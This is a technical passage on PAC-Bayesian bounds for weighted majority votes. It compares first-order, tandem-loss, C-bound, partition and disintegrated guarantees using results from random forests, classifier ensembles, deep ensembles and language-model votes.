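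No replication of the three-way comparison appears to have been published. A complete solution to Seldin's exercise would not be one, because the exercise requires the errors of the weighted vote and the baseline but not those of the randomized classifier or the best weak SVM. An optional extension replaces the bound with one based on the tandem loss, which applies directly to the vote. Students would have to estimate the tandem loss of each pair of SVMs on points that neither used for training. On Ionosphere, where each SVM trains on 35 of 200 points, that leaves at least 130 points per pair, compared with 165 for a single SVM.

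## When does the majority vote clearly beat a random draw?

In a random forest, the majority vote often makes far fewer mistakes than a randomly drawn tree, whereas in the SVM experiment the vote and the random draw had almost the same error. The size of the gain depends on how often the trees disagree and how the learner sets their weights. Weights that minimize the first-order bound can remove most of the gain.

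### The gain from voting in random forests

Masegosa and colleagues trained forests of 100 equally weighted trees on 17 public datasets, tested them on a held-out fifth of the data, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They trained each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement and is the same size as the training set, but misses a little over a third of its points. These out-of-bag points served as that tree's validation set. To make the trees differ further, they considered only a random subset of the features at each split.

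The table shows five of the datasets. The average tree error, disagreement and tandem loss come from out-of-bag points, and the vote error comes from the test set.

| Dataset | Average tree error | Disagreement | Tandem loss | Vote error | Error removed by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten labels) | 0.187 | 0.274 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 83% |
| Splice | 0.176 | 0.252 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 83% |
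| Cod-RNA | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 52% |
| SVMguide1 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 32% |
| Adult | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.121 | 0.169 | 19% |

The trees for Splice and Adult are about equally accurate, but voting removes most of the error on Splice and less than a fifth of it on Adult. With two labels and an average error of 0.176, two Splice trees can disagree on at most 29% of inputs. They disagree on 25%, so their errors are close to independent. The Adult trees could disagree on up to 33% of inputs but do so on only 17%, so they mostly fail on the same people.

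The rows are sorted from the highest to the lowest ratio of disagreement to average error, and the gain from voting falls in nearly the same order. The one clear exception among the 17 datasets is w1a. Theisen and colleagues expect voting to help little when the ratio is below 1, but on w1a the ratio is 0.92 and the vote still removed 40% of the error. The ratio is therefore a good guide to the size of the gain, but 1 is not a sharp threshold.

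The vote can improve even when the average tree gets worse. When Masegosa and colleagues halved the size of the bootstrap samples, the average tree error on Adult rose from 0.209 to 0.211, but disagreement between trees rose from 0.174 to 0.194 and the vote's error fell from 0.169 to 0.164. On MNIST, the same change raised the average tree error from 0.187 to 0.206 and the vote's error from 0.031 to 0.036.

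### What happens when a learner minimizes the first-order bound

The forests above give every tree the same weight. A learner might hope to do better by choosing the weights that minimize the PAC-Bayes-λ bound, as Thiemann and colleagues did for their SVMs. Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018), in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*, tried this on seven two-label datasets, using half of each dataset for testing. The guarantee became tighter, but the vote mostly became worse:

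| Dataset | Vote error, equal weights | Vote error, first-order weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.170 |
| Letter:OQ (telling O from Q) | 0.051 | 0.061 |
| Letter:DO (telling D from O) | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Credit-A | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| Letter:AB (telling A from B) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Mushroom | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.079 | 0.069 |

The loss on Adult is about 400 extra mistakes on roughly 22,600 test points, far more than chance would explain. The gain on Tic-Tac-Toe is about five fewer mistakes on 479 test points and could easily be luck. Lorenzen and colleagues found that the minimization had put most of the weight on a few trees, so the other trees could no longer outvote them when they were wrong.

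Their trees considered every feature at each split, which made them accurate but similar. Masegosa and colleagues used more varied trees, and first-order weights hurt the vote more, raising its error from 0.031 to 0.160 on MNIST and from 0.030 to 0.113 on Splice. The error rose on every dataset except Mushroom, where it stayed at zero.

The weight concentrates so readily because concentrating it adds little to the bound. On MNIST, each tree has about 20,400 out-of-bag points. Moving all the weight from 100 trees to one raises the KL divergence by ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the guarantee for the random draw. A single tree whose validation error is half a point below the average is enough to offset that. The best λ is then about 0.08, and a tree with an error rate half a point higher than the best tree's makes about 100 more mistakes, so it gets less than a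 thousandth of the best tree's weight. The bound doesn't account for the loss of error cancellation. On MNIST, the first-order guarantee for the vote improved from about 0.40 to 0.38 while the vote's actual error rose fivefold.

In *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021) repeated the forest experiment ten times per dataset and also recorded the weighted average error of the trees. The last two columns show weights that minimize the tandem-loss bound, a second-order bound explained below.

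| Dataset | Vote error, equal weights | Average tree error, first-order weights | Vote error, first-order weights | Average tree error, tandem weights | Vote error, tandem weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.032 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.184 | 0.032 |
| Splice | 0.030 | 0.107 | 0.109 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Adult | 0.169 | 0.200 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.170 |

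First-order weights are meant to minimize the random draw's error, and they give it a lower error than tandem weights do. But with first-order weights, the random draw and the majority vote have nearly the same error, even though the same trees with other weights vote far more accurately than any single tree predicts. The average errors are probably out-of-bag figures, which selection makes slightly too low, but this bias is too small to explain the pattern.

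Thiemann and colleagues chose their SVM weights in the same way, so their near-tie may be partly due to the weights rather than the classifiers. They did not test a vote weighted by shared mistakes, so it is unknown whether one would have beaten the best SVM.

### The tandem-loss bound

Masegosa and colleagues replaced the average error in the bound with the tandem loss, which measures shared mistakes. Their derivation has four steps.

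**From the vote to pairs.** When the vote errs, the weight W on wrong labels is at least one half, so 4W² is at least 1. Averaging over all examples gives

vote error ≤ 4 E[W²] = 4 × tandem loss.

With two labels, the tandem loss is the average error minus half the disagreement, so this limit is lower than twice the average error exactly when the disagreement exceeds the average error. The limit is 0.20 for Splice, below the first-order limit of 0.35, but 0.49 for Adult, above the first-order limit of 0.42.

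The PAC-Bayes-λ inequality applies to any finite set of rules that are right or wrong on each point. Here each rule is a pair of trees, which counts as wrong when both trees are wrong. A pair has prior π(h)π(h′) and posterior ρ(h)ρ(h′). The log of the posterior-to-prior ratio is a sum of two terms, one for each tree, and each term averages to KL(ρ‖π) under the posterior. The complexity term for pairs is therefore 2 KL(ρ‖π).

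A learner can estimate how often two trees fail together only on points that neither tree was trained on. In the MNIST forests, each tree has at least 20,400 out-of-bag points, but two trees may share only about 7,300. For Splice, the numbers are about 900 and 290. The n in the bound is the smallest number of out-of-bag points shared by any two trees.

**The bound.** Combining these steps shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all posteriors and all λ between 0 and 2:

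vote error ≤ 4 × [ T̂(ρ) / (1 − λ/2) + (2 KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (nλ(1 − λ/2)) ],

where T̂(ρ) is the tandem loss measured on the shared validation points. After choosing ρ and λ, the learner can get a slightly lower number from the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality for pairs.

For MNIST with equal weights, the KL term is zero and T̂ is 0.077, so the guarantee is 0.359, compared with 0.396 from the first-order bound. Both are very loose, since the vote's actual error is 0.031. For Splice, the guarantee is 0.437, more than twice the 0.20 it would be if the tandem loss were known exactly, because 290 shared points leave so much uncertainty about that loss. Smaller bootstrap samples leave more points for validation. Halving their size tripled the overlap and lowered the Splice guarantee to 0.358, but raised the vote's error from 0.030 to 0.034.

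With equal weights, the tandem-loss bound was lower than the first-order bound on only five datasets. Its main use is in choosing the weights.

### Why the tandem loss keeps weight on many trees

Suppose that all trees have the same error p and that any two of them fail together with probability t. If k trees share the weight equally, a random pair is the same tree twice with probability 1/k, so the tandem loss is

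t + (p − t)/k.

The MNIST forest has p = 0.187 and t ≈ 0.076. Its tandem loss is 0.187 with one tree, 0.087 with ten and 0.077 with a hundred, while the average error stays at 0.187. Going from a hundred trees to one more than doubles the tandem loss but changes the first-order bound only through the small KL term.

For the first-order bound, the best weights fall exponentially with each member's number of mistakes. Setting the gradient of the tandem-loss bound to zero for a fixed λ gives weights of a similar form:

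ρ(h) ∝ π(h) exp(−λ × expected number of mistakes that h shares with a member drawn from ρ).

A tree that often errs can keep its weight if it errs where the others are right. Its weight is still limited, because the more weight a tree has, the more likely a random draw is to pick that same tree and share all its mistakes.

Because ρ appears on both sides, there is no closed-form solution. Masegosa and colleagues start from equal weights and alternate between gradient descent on ρ and the closed-form update for λ. For fixed λ, the bound would be convex in ρ if the learner measured every pair on the same points. When the overlap differs between pairs, the bound may not be convex, so the procedure may stop at a local minimum.

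In the forests, tandem weights mostly matched equal weights and rarely did much better. In Masegosa and colleagues' runs, switching from equal to tandem weights lowered the vote's error from 0.0402 to 0.0396 on Cod-RNA and raised it from 0.036 to 0.038 on the 26-label Letter dataset. This is unsurprising, because the same random procedure produces every tree, so there is little reason to weight some trees more than others.

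Weighting matters more when the members are unequal. Wu and colleagues combined seven different classifiers: three nearest-neighbour rules, a decision tree, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes. First-order weighting gave almost the same result as picking the best classifier. An equal vote had a lower error than the best classifier on only 8 of 17 datasets, and on Sensorless its error was 0.182, compared with 0.021 for the best classifier. The vote with tandem weights matched the best classifier on Sensorless and beat it on 14 datasets. On Cod-RNA, it had an error of 0.055, compared with 0.064 for the best classifier and 0.071 for the equal vote.

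### Spreading to reduce selection and spreading to cancel errors

A learner can spread the posterior over several classifiers to avoid relying on one that scored best by chance, or to let the classifiers correct one another's errors. Only the first reason disappears as validation data accumulate.

Suppose three classifiers err independently, with true errors of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12, and the learner has enough validation data to know these numbers exactly. This removes selection risk, so the best posterior for a random draw puts all its weight on the first classifier and has an error of 0.10. Minimizing the tandem loss instead gives weights of about 0.39, 0.31 and 0.31. Any two classifiers then outvote the third, and the vote's error is 0.036. A random draw with the same weights has an error of 0.112, which is worse than using the first classifier alone.

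The two aims can also conflict when the set contains near-duplicates. Take nine copies of a classifier X and one each of Y and Z, where X, Y and Z err independently with probability 0.20. Equal weights avoid selection, since their KL divergence is zero. But X's copies then hold nine elevenths of the weight and decide every vote, so the vote's error is 0.20. Giving the nine copies a third of the weight between them and Y and Z a third each lets errors cancel and lowers the vote's error to 0.104. These weights have a KL divergence of 0.57, which is doubled in the tandem-loss bound.

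Hauptvogel and Igel (2024) make a related criticism of Bayesian averaging in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*. A Bayesian posterior over neural networks expresses uncertainty about which single network is best. Under standard conditions, the posterior narrows around one network as data accumulate, and the networks drawn from it become too similar for a vote to correct their errors. Giving little weight to the most likely network can make sense in a vote, but such a weighting is hard to justify as a belief about which network is best.

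Their experiments show the same split in the weights. In the plotted examples, minimizing a first-order bound put all the weight on one network, while minimizing the tandem-loss bound spread it over many. They also built ensembles from checkpoints, which are versions of a network saved during training. On CIFAR-100, an image task with 100 labels, adding four earlier checkpoints from each of 24 training runs and weighting all the networks equally lowered accuracy from 0.794 to 0.780. With weights from the tandem-loss bound, accuracy was 0.793.

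Across seven combinations of network and dataset, an equally weighted ensemble made 12% to 24% fewer errors than the best single network. Tandem weights performed within about 0.1 percentage points of equal weights when each training run contributed only its final network. Tandem weights also require extra labelled data to measure shared mistakes, so equal weights are a reasonable default for networks trained in the same way. These ensembles averaged the networks' predicted probabilities instead of counting votes, but with tandem weights the two rules differed by at most 0.2 percentage points in accuracy.

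### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly confirms that combining the members of an ensemble beats drawing one at random. Whether it also beats the best member depends on how much the members differ in accuracy and how often they make the same errors.

The gain is reliable when the members are retrained versions of the same model. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested ensembles of up to eight copies of TabICLv2, a neural network for tabular data, on 170 classification and 85 regression datasets. Every added copy helped, and four copies gave about 85% of the gain from eight. This is close to the prediction of the formula for k equal members. The gain over one member is proportional to 1 − 1/k, so four members should give 0.75/0.875, or 86%, of the gain from eight. The formula is exact for tandem loss and squared error, but the study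 used other measures, so the match may be partly luck.

The gains from ensembling are often small. *LoMETab* (2026) reproduces benchmark results in which ensembling a standard neural network raised accuracy from 0.778 to 0.791 on a wine dataset and from 0.853 to 0.864 on a speech dataset. Each gain is about one standard deviation between runs. *Beyond IID* (2026) reviews tabular comparisons in which five averaged models clearly outperformed one. Averaging five models trained on different parts of the data also beat a single model retrained on all of it for one type of neural network, but not consistently for LightGBM, which builds trees in sequence.

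In some settings, the voters make nearly the same errors, so combining them cancels almost nothing. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) fitted models to noise-free data generated from physical formulas. Combining differently tuned versions of a model measurably improved only one of the model types, and the selection procedure typically returned the single best version. The paper attributes this to the absence of noise, which makes all the versions converge on the same function and therefore make the same errors.

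Language models differ much more in quality than decision trees in a forest, and they give the same wrong answer more often than their individual error rates would predict. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 language models produce their answers from how well their responses to open-ended prompts compress together. Models that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten separate benchmarks. When five models voted and an answer needed at least three votes, groups chosen to differ on the measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, and slightly more correct ones.

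Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible group of three models from pools of 20 to 30. The majority vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning), 4.68% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 0.61% on MuSiQue (questions that require combining facts from several documents). On average, the vote was 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best member. The comparison slightly favours the best member, because Kim identified it using the same questions as for scoring the vote.

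In every group, another member was right on some question that the best member got wrong, so the models complemented one another. But two weaker models can outvote a strong one. If three models err independently with probabilities 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25, their average error is 0.20 and the vote's error is exactly 0.10, the same as the best member's. Language models' errors tend to coincide, so the vote would usually do worse than the best member.

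*Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (2025) found a milder version of this with baseball forecasts. Every three-model vote was slightly less accurate than the best single model, but even the worst vote would have ranked third among the single models. A learner who could not tell which model was best would therefore have lost little accuracy by voting.

Weights chosen on validation data can recover some of the advantage over the best member, but they bring back the selection problem. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, a weighted ensemble of all the models outperformed every individual model. The models with the highest weights did not always rank highest on the test data. *TabArena* suggests that this is probably because the weighting favours models that do better on validation data than on test data.

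## What can be guaranteed for the majority vote itself?

Practitioners usually want to deploy one fixed classifier, but the tightest PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a classifier drawn at random. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer. Doubling the bound for the random classifier gives a valid bound for the majority vote, but often a very loose one. For the MNIST forests, it gave about 0.40 for a vote with an error of 0.031.

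### The C-bound

The C-bound uses both the mean and the variance of W, the weight on the wrong label. Let R be the average error E[W] and T the tandem loss E[W²], so that the variance of W is T − R². The Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality limits how often a random quantity Z with variance V exceeds its mean by ε or more:

P(Z ≥ E[Z] + ε) ≤ V / (V + ε²).

The vote errs only when W is at least one half, which is 1/2 − R above its mean. Setting ε = 1/2 − R gives, whenever R is below one half,

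vote error ≤ (T − R²) / (T − R + 1/4).

Leo Breiman used this bound for random forests in 2001, and later PAC-Bayesian papers gave it its name.

The C-bound can go to zero even if every member is mediocre. Suppose M equally weighted members err independently with probability 0.30. Twice the average error is 0.60 for any M, and four times the tandem loss stays above 0.36. But the variance of W is 0.21/M, so the C-bound falls from 0.20 with 21 members to 0.05 with 101 and 0.005 with 1,001. As members are added, W settles near 0.30 on every input and rarely reaches one half.

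The C-bound is never higher than four times the tandem loss. But with two labels, twice the average error is lower than both bounds when the disagreement is smaller than the average error.

Even with R and T known exactly, the C-bound can be far above the vote's error. For the MNIST forests, the bound would be 0.30. W would have the same mean and variance if it were exactly 0.5 on 30% of inputs and about 0.05 on the rest, and the vote could then err on that 30%. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can rule this case out.

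In practice, the learner must estimate R and T, which both appear in the C-bound's denominator. For the Splice forest, the measured values give a C-bound of 0.15. But with only about 290 shared validation points, the learner can be confident only that T is below about 0.114 and R below about 0.23. The worst case within those limits gives a C-bound of about 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.437 from the tandem-loss bound.

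Leblanc and Germain computed C-bound guarantees for votes over decision stumps, which are rules that compare one feature with one threshold. The C-bound was higher than the doubled bound on all seven two-label datasets. On Adult, for instance, the C-bound was 0.745 and the doubled bound was 0.469.

The C-bound is also hard to minimize. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier researchers could minimize it directly only when there were two labels, the set of classifiers contained the exact opposite of each one, and the prior and posterior were restricted. Others minimized a substitute.

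### The Chebyshev-Cantelli bound with PAC-Bayes-Bennett

Wu and colleagues removed the estimated quantities from the denominator. For any number μ below one half, W can reach one half only if (W − μ)² is at least (1/2 − μ)². Markov's inequality then gives

vote error ≤ E[(W − μ)²] / (1/2 − μ)² = (T − 2μR + μ²) / (1/2 − μ)².

At μ = 0, the bound is four times the tandem loss. The best value, μ = (R/2 − T)/(1/2 − R), gives the C-bound. The learner chooses μ, so the denominator is known and errors in estimating R or T affect only the numerator.

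Wu and colleagues derived two guarantees from this inequality. The simpler one bounds T and R separately with PAC-Bayes-λ inequalities. The other, the Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett bound, estimates E[(W − μ)²] directly. It assigns each pair of members a loss of (1 − μ)² when both are wrong, μ² when both are right and −μ(1 − μ) when only one is wrong, and the average of this loss over pairs drawn from the posterior is E[(W − μ)²].

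To bound it, Wu and colleagues proved the PAC-Bayes-Bennett inequality, which takes the variance of a loss into account. For a loss whose values span an interval of length b, and a number γ > 0 fixed in advance, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors,

average true loss ≤ average validation loss + (e^(γb) − γb − 1)/(γb²) × average variance + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(γn).

The guarantee is tight when the loss varies little from one example to the next. However, the learner must also estimate the variance, which requires another bound, and trying several values of γ loosens the guarantee because it requires a union bound.

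In Wu and colleagues' random forests, weights that minimized the Bennett version of the bound often gave a more accurate vote than weights that minimized the tandem-loss bound, but the Bennett bound was consistently looser, mainly because of the union bounds. The simpler version was about as tight as the tandem-loss bound for forests and usually tighter for votes over different kinds of classifiers.

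### Drawing a vector of voting weights

A learner can also draw N members at random for each input and let them vote. If the full vote errs, each drawn member is wrong with probability at least one half, so with probability at least one half, at least half of the N are wrong. The full vote's error is therefore at most twice the error of this small random vote. As N grows, the small vote's error approaches the full vote's, but the complexity term contains N times the KL divergence and the factor of two remains.

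In *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues, 2021), the learner instead draws a vector of voting weights for each input, one weight per member, and takes the weighted vote of the entire set. The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality then applies to these votes rather than to individual members, so it bounds the average error of the drawn votes with no factor of two.

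They draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one positive parameter per member. A member's average weight is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum makes the drawn weights vary less. On a given example, the total weight of the wrong members follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the sum of the wrong members' Dirichlet parameters and the sum of the right members'. This gives an exact formula for the probability that a drawn vote errs, which the learner can minimize by gradient descent.

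In the ten-input example, Dirichlet parameters of 8, 7 and 5 give members A, B and C their original weights on average. The drawn votes have an average error of 0.128, compared with 0.225 for drawing one member and 0.10 for the fixed vote. With parameters ten times as large, the average error is almost exactly 0.10. As the parameters shrink towards zero, almost every draw puts nearly all the weight on one member, and the average error approaches 0.225.

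Predictions are still random, mostly on inputs where the members are nearly evenly split.

The complexity term is also larger. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters 8, 7 and 5 has a KL divergence of 1.24 from a Dirichlet prior with all parameters equal to 1, compared with 0.02 for drawing a single member. Once the parameters are large, multiplying them all by ten adds about 1.15 to the divergence for each member after the first, or about 114 for a set of 100 members. Zantedeschi and colleagues point out that the penalty is the same if the members are near-copies of one another.

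Even so, their guarantees were lower than the doubled, tandem-loss and N-member bounds on every real dataset they tried. Test errors were generally similar.

A learner who wants a fixed rule can use the average weights. If this fixed vote errs on an input, a drawn vote errs there with probability at least one half. The fixed vote's error is therefore again bounded by twice an average error, this time that of the drawn votes.

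### Shrinking the factor of two

Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation between a fixed rule and a randomized one. Let a be the randomized rule's error on the inputs that the fixed rule gets right, and b its error on the inputs that the fixed rule gets wrong. The randomized rule's overall error is then a(1 − L) + bL, where L is the fixed rule's error, so

L = (randomized error − a) / (b − a).

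In the ten-input example, a is about 0.167 and b is 0.75, so the formula gives (0.225 − 0.167)/(0.75 − 0.167) = 0.10, which is the vote's error.

The learner does not know a and b, but any lower limits on them give a valid bound. The limits a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1/2 give the factor of two. The weights can give a better limit on b. With weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no group of members has a total weight between 0.50 and 0.60, so whenever the vote errs, the members that are wrong have a total weight of at least 0.60. The factor then falls from 2 to 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67. Finding this limit means finding the most even split of the weights, which is the partition problem. It is hard in the worst case, but solving it took at most about an eighth of a second on average in these experiments.

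This partition bound is tightest when the weights are very uneven. With 100 equal weights, the members can split 50 to 50, so the factor is still 2. Therefore, after minimizing the bound for the randomized rule, Leblanc and Germain adjust the weights to make an even split impossible, for instance by setting small weights to zero and increasing large ones.

The table gives their results on six of the twelve datasets. The first four use decision stumps, and the last two use random forests of 200 trees.

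| Dataset | Doubled bound | Test error | Partition bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.122 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| SVMguide1 | 0.174 | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.070 |
| Haberman | 0.752 | 0.265 | 0.378 | 0.265 |
| Adult | 0.469 | 0.222 | 0.232 | 0.217 |
| Pendigits | 0.120 | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.014 |
| MNIST | 0.269 | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.226 |

The partition bound was the lowest on all twelve datasets. On Mushrooms, SVMguide1 and Haberman, it was half or very nearly half the doubled bound, so the factor fell from 2 to about 1. That can happen only if one member has almost all the weight, so these guarantees effectively cover a single decision stump. For a single member, the union bound that uses the kl divergence would be even lower.

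On MNIST, the vote with the lowest partition bound, 0.236, had a test error of 0.226, close to what one would expect from a single tree. Leblanc and Germain also trained a vote whose random counterpart draws Dirichlet weights. Its partition bound was higher, at 0.313, but its test error was only 0.043. Choosing the vote with the lower bound would therefore have led to about five times as many mistakes.

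### Drawing the weights once and keeping them

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, avoid the factor of two by fixing one random vote. The learner chooses a Dirichlet distribution Q from the data, as in Zantedeschi and colleagues' method, but draws a weight vector w only once and uses it for every prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and that draw,

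kl(validation error of the drawn vote ‖ its true error) ≤ (ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

where P is the Dirichlet prior and Q(w) and P(w) are the two densities at w. This is a disintegrated bound for whole votes instead of single members.

Averaged over draws from Q, ln(Q(w)/P(w)) equals the KL divergence, so fixing the vote does not raise the penalty on average, though the penalty for a particular draw can be higher or lower. The guarantee covers one draw, so a learner who draws several vectors and keeps the best has to correct for that choice.

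Bastian and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets, with ten runs on each, and held out a fifth of the data for testing. The table shows the same six datasets as before. The last column gives a guarantee calculated only from the test error and the number of test points.

| Dataset | Doubled bound | Test error | Bound for one drawn vote | Test error | Bound from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
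| Mushrooms | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| SVMguide1 | 0.178 | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Haberman | 0.757 | 0.255 | 0.515 | 0.268 | 0.42 |
| Adult | 0.469 | 0.221 | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.254 |
| Pendigits | 0.217 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| MNIST | 0.472 | 0.224 | 0.160 | 0.148 | 0.155 |

The bound for the drawn vote was lower than the doubled bound on all 15 datasets. Keeping one draw gave a bound only slightly higher than drawing new weights for every prediction, except on small datasets. The two bounds were 0.160 and 0.159 on MNIST, but 0.51 and 0.42 on Haberman, which has about 245 training points.

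For the datasets with more than two labels, Bastian and colleagues trained one forest on each half of the training data and validated it on the other half. The resulting guarantee bounds the average error of the two forests' majority votes, so it does not directly cover a single vote of all the trees.

The MNIST rows of the two tables are not directly comparable. Bastian and colleagues probably used much weaker forests, since every method in their experiments had a test error of at least 0.14 on MNIST, compared with 0.031 for Masegosa and colleagues' forests.

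A poor classifier can also have a tight bound. On Adult, the drawn votes had a test error of 0.2407 in all ten runs. This is almost equal to the share of people in the dataset who earn more than $50,000, so the votes probably predicted the lower income for everyone. Weights that minimized the tandem-loss bound gave a test error of 0.170, although their bound was looser, at 0.533.

### A separate validation set

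The simplest guarantee uses labelled points that played no part in training the members or choosing the weights. The vote is then one rule fixed in advance, so the union bound with the kl divergence applies with m = 1. With n such points,

kl(error on the held-out points ‖ true error) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

This bound applies to the vote itself, so it needs no factor of two, KL term or estimate of how often members err together. In the table above, it is lower than the bound for the drawn vote on all six datasets. With 10,000 held-out images, it would be about 0.048 for Leblanc and Germain's accurate MNIST vote, compared with 0.313 for the partition bound.

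Holding out a validation set leaves less data for training. In Lorenzen and colleagues' random-forest tests, a separate validation set gave the tightest bound in every case, but the forests trained on the remaining points predicted worse in most experiments. This matters most for small datasets. On Haberman, holding out a fifth of the patients still gives a guarantee no better than 0.42.

Holding out data does little harm when there is plenty of it. Masegosa and colleagues built their MNIST forests from 56,000 points. Holding out 1,000 of them would barely weaken the forest, and a vote with an error of 0.031 on those points would have a guaranteed error of at most about 0.046.

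Using the held-out points to choose among a few majority votes loosens the error guarantee only slightly. With 1,000 points and an observed error of 0.03, comparing ten candidates raises the upper bound from 0.045 to 0.051. A learner can therefore train a few votes with different PAC-Bayesian bounds as objectives, then use the same held-out points to choose one and certify it.

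## How much spreading is enough to prevent overfitting?

If the selection strength λ is too large, the learner strongly favors the member with the fewest mistakes, whose low count may be partly luck, while a λ that is too small makes little use of the data. The theory suggests that λ should shrink roughly like 1/√n as the number of validation points n grows.

### Two costs that pull λ in opposite directions

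Suppose the learner fixes λ before seeing the data, uses a uniform prior and validates all m members on the same n points. Replacing one of those points changes each member's mistake count by at most one, so it changes the weight of any member relative to another by a factor of at most e^(2λ). This changes the probability that a member drawn from the posterior errs on a given input by at most λ/2. The expected optimism of the randomized classifier is therefore at most λ/2, however many members there are.

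A small λ has a cost of its own, because it leaves weight on members that made more mistakes. As in the calculation for Adult, the average validation error exceeds the winner's by at most ln m/(λn). The winner's expected validation error is no higher than the best member's true error. Adding these up gives

expected true error ≤ best member's true error + λ/2 + ln m/(λn).

With 2,000 members and 1,900 points, the last two terms add up to 0.16 at λ = 0.30, 0.09 at λ = 0.09 and 0.41 at λ = 0.01. The sum is lowest at λ = √(2 ln m/n), which is about 0.09 here. These are upper bounds, and a typical learner would do much better. For a non-uniform prior, ln(1/π(h)) for the best member h replaces ln m, so the argument also covers infinite sets. Both terms go to zero as n grows if λ goes to zero while λn goes to infinity.

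### A posterior that overfits however much data arrive

Zhu and colleagues worked out what happens when a learner spreads the posterior too little. Their rule chooses the posterior ρ that minimizes

n × B(average error on the data) + c × KL(ρ‖π),

where B(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy and KL is also in bits. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to record which labels the classifier gets wrong. The number c sets the price of moving away from the prior, so a larger c means more spreading.

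With c = 1, the rule gives an empirical Bayes posterior. It assumes that one member is correct except for random label noise at a constant rate, estimates that rate from the data, and applies Bayes' rule to the members.

The table shows the worst-case true error of the randomized classifier as n goes to infinity with c fixed. "Attainable" means some posterior with a KL divergence of at most 10 bits has that true error. The values come from the formula that Zhu and colleagues prove is exact.

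| c | Limit when 0.10 is attainable | Limit when 0.20 is attainable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

For c up to 1, the limit is 1 − 2^(−B(L)/c), where L is the attainable error. The limit is highest relative to L for easy problems. When L is 0.01, the limit at c = 1 is about 0.054, more than five times L.

The worst case uses an infinite list of members. One good member has a true error of 0.10 and a prior weight of 0.1. All the others have a true error of, say, 0.25, make their mistakes independently, and have prior weights that fall roughly like 1/i for the i-th member. A bad member has a probability of 0.75^1,000 of making no mistakes on 1,000 points, so the first one to do so typically appears after about 10^125 members. This lucky member needs about 432 bits for its prior weight and none for mistakes.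 The good member needs only 3 bits for its prior weight, but about 469 for its roughly 100 mistakes. At c = 1 the lucky member has the lower total, so the posterior moves to it. Both totals grow in proportion to n, so more data do not help. At c = 2 the bits for prior weight double, which raises the lucky member's total to about 865 bits and the good member's to only 476.

This is consistent with the argument for hard selection, which assumed that the learner had no reason to expect any member to be better than another. Here the prior gives the good member far more weight than any of the lucky ones, but under this rule the data override that advantage too easily.

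### Randomizing alone does not prevent it

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, earlier studied a rule that picks a single member. It minimizes the same kind of sum, with c × log₂(1/π(h)) in place of the KL term. The worst-case limits are identical, so for the same c, a learner that may spread its posterior gets no better worst-case guarantee than one that must pick a single member. In the bad example, the learner may spread its posterior, but the objective is lower when the posterior concentrates on lucky members.

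Voting does not reliably help either. In 2004, Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* had already shown that a Bayesian learner can fail in this way, whether it uses its most probable classifier or a posterior-weighted vote. In their construction, some inputs are hard, and the bad classifiers do slightly worse than chance on them. When the best classifier's error is 0.20, the error of either rule can stay near 0.36 for any amount of data. They also proved that the vote's long-run average error is at most B(L), which is 0.47 when the best error L is 0.10.

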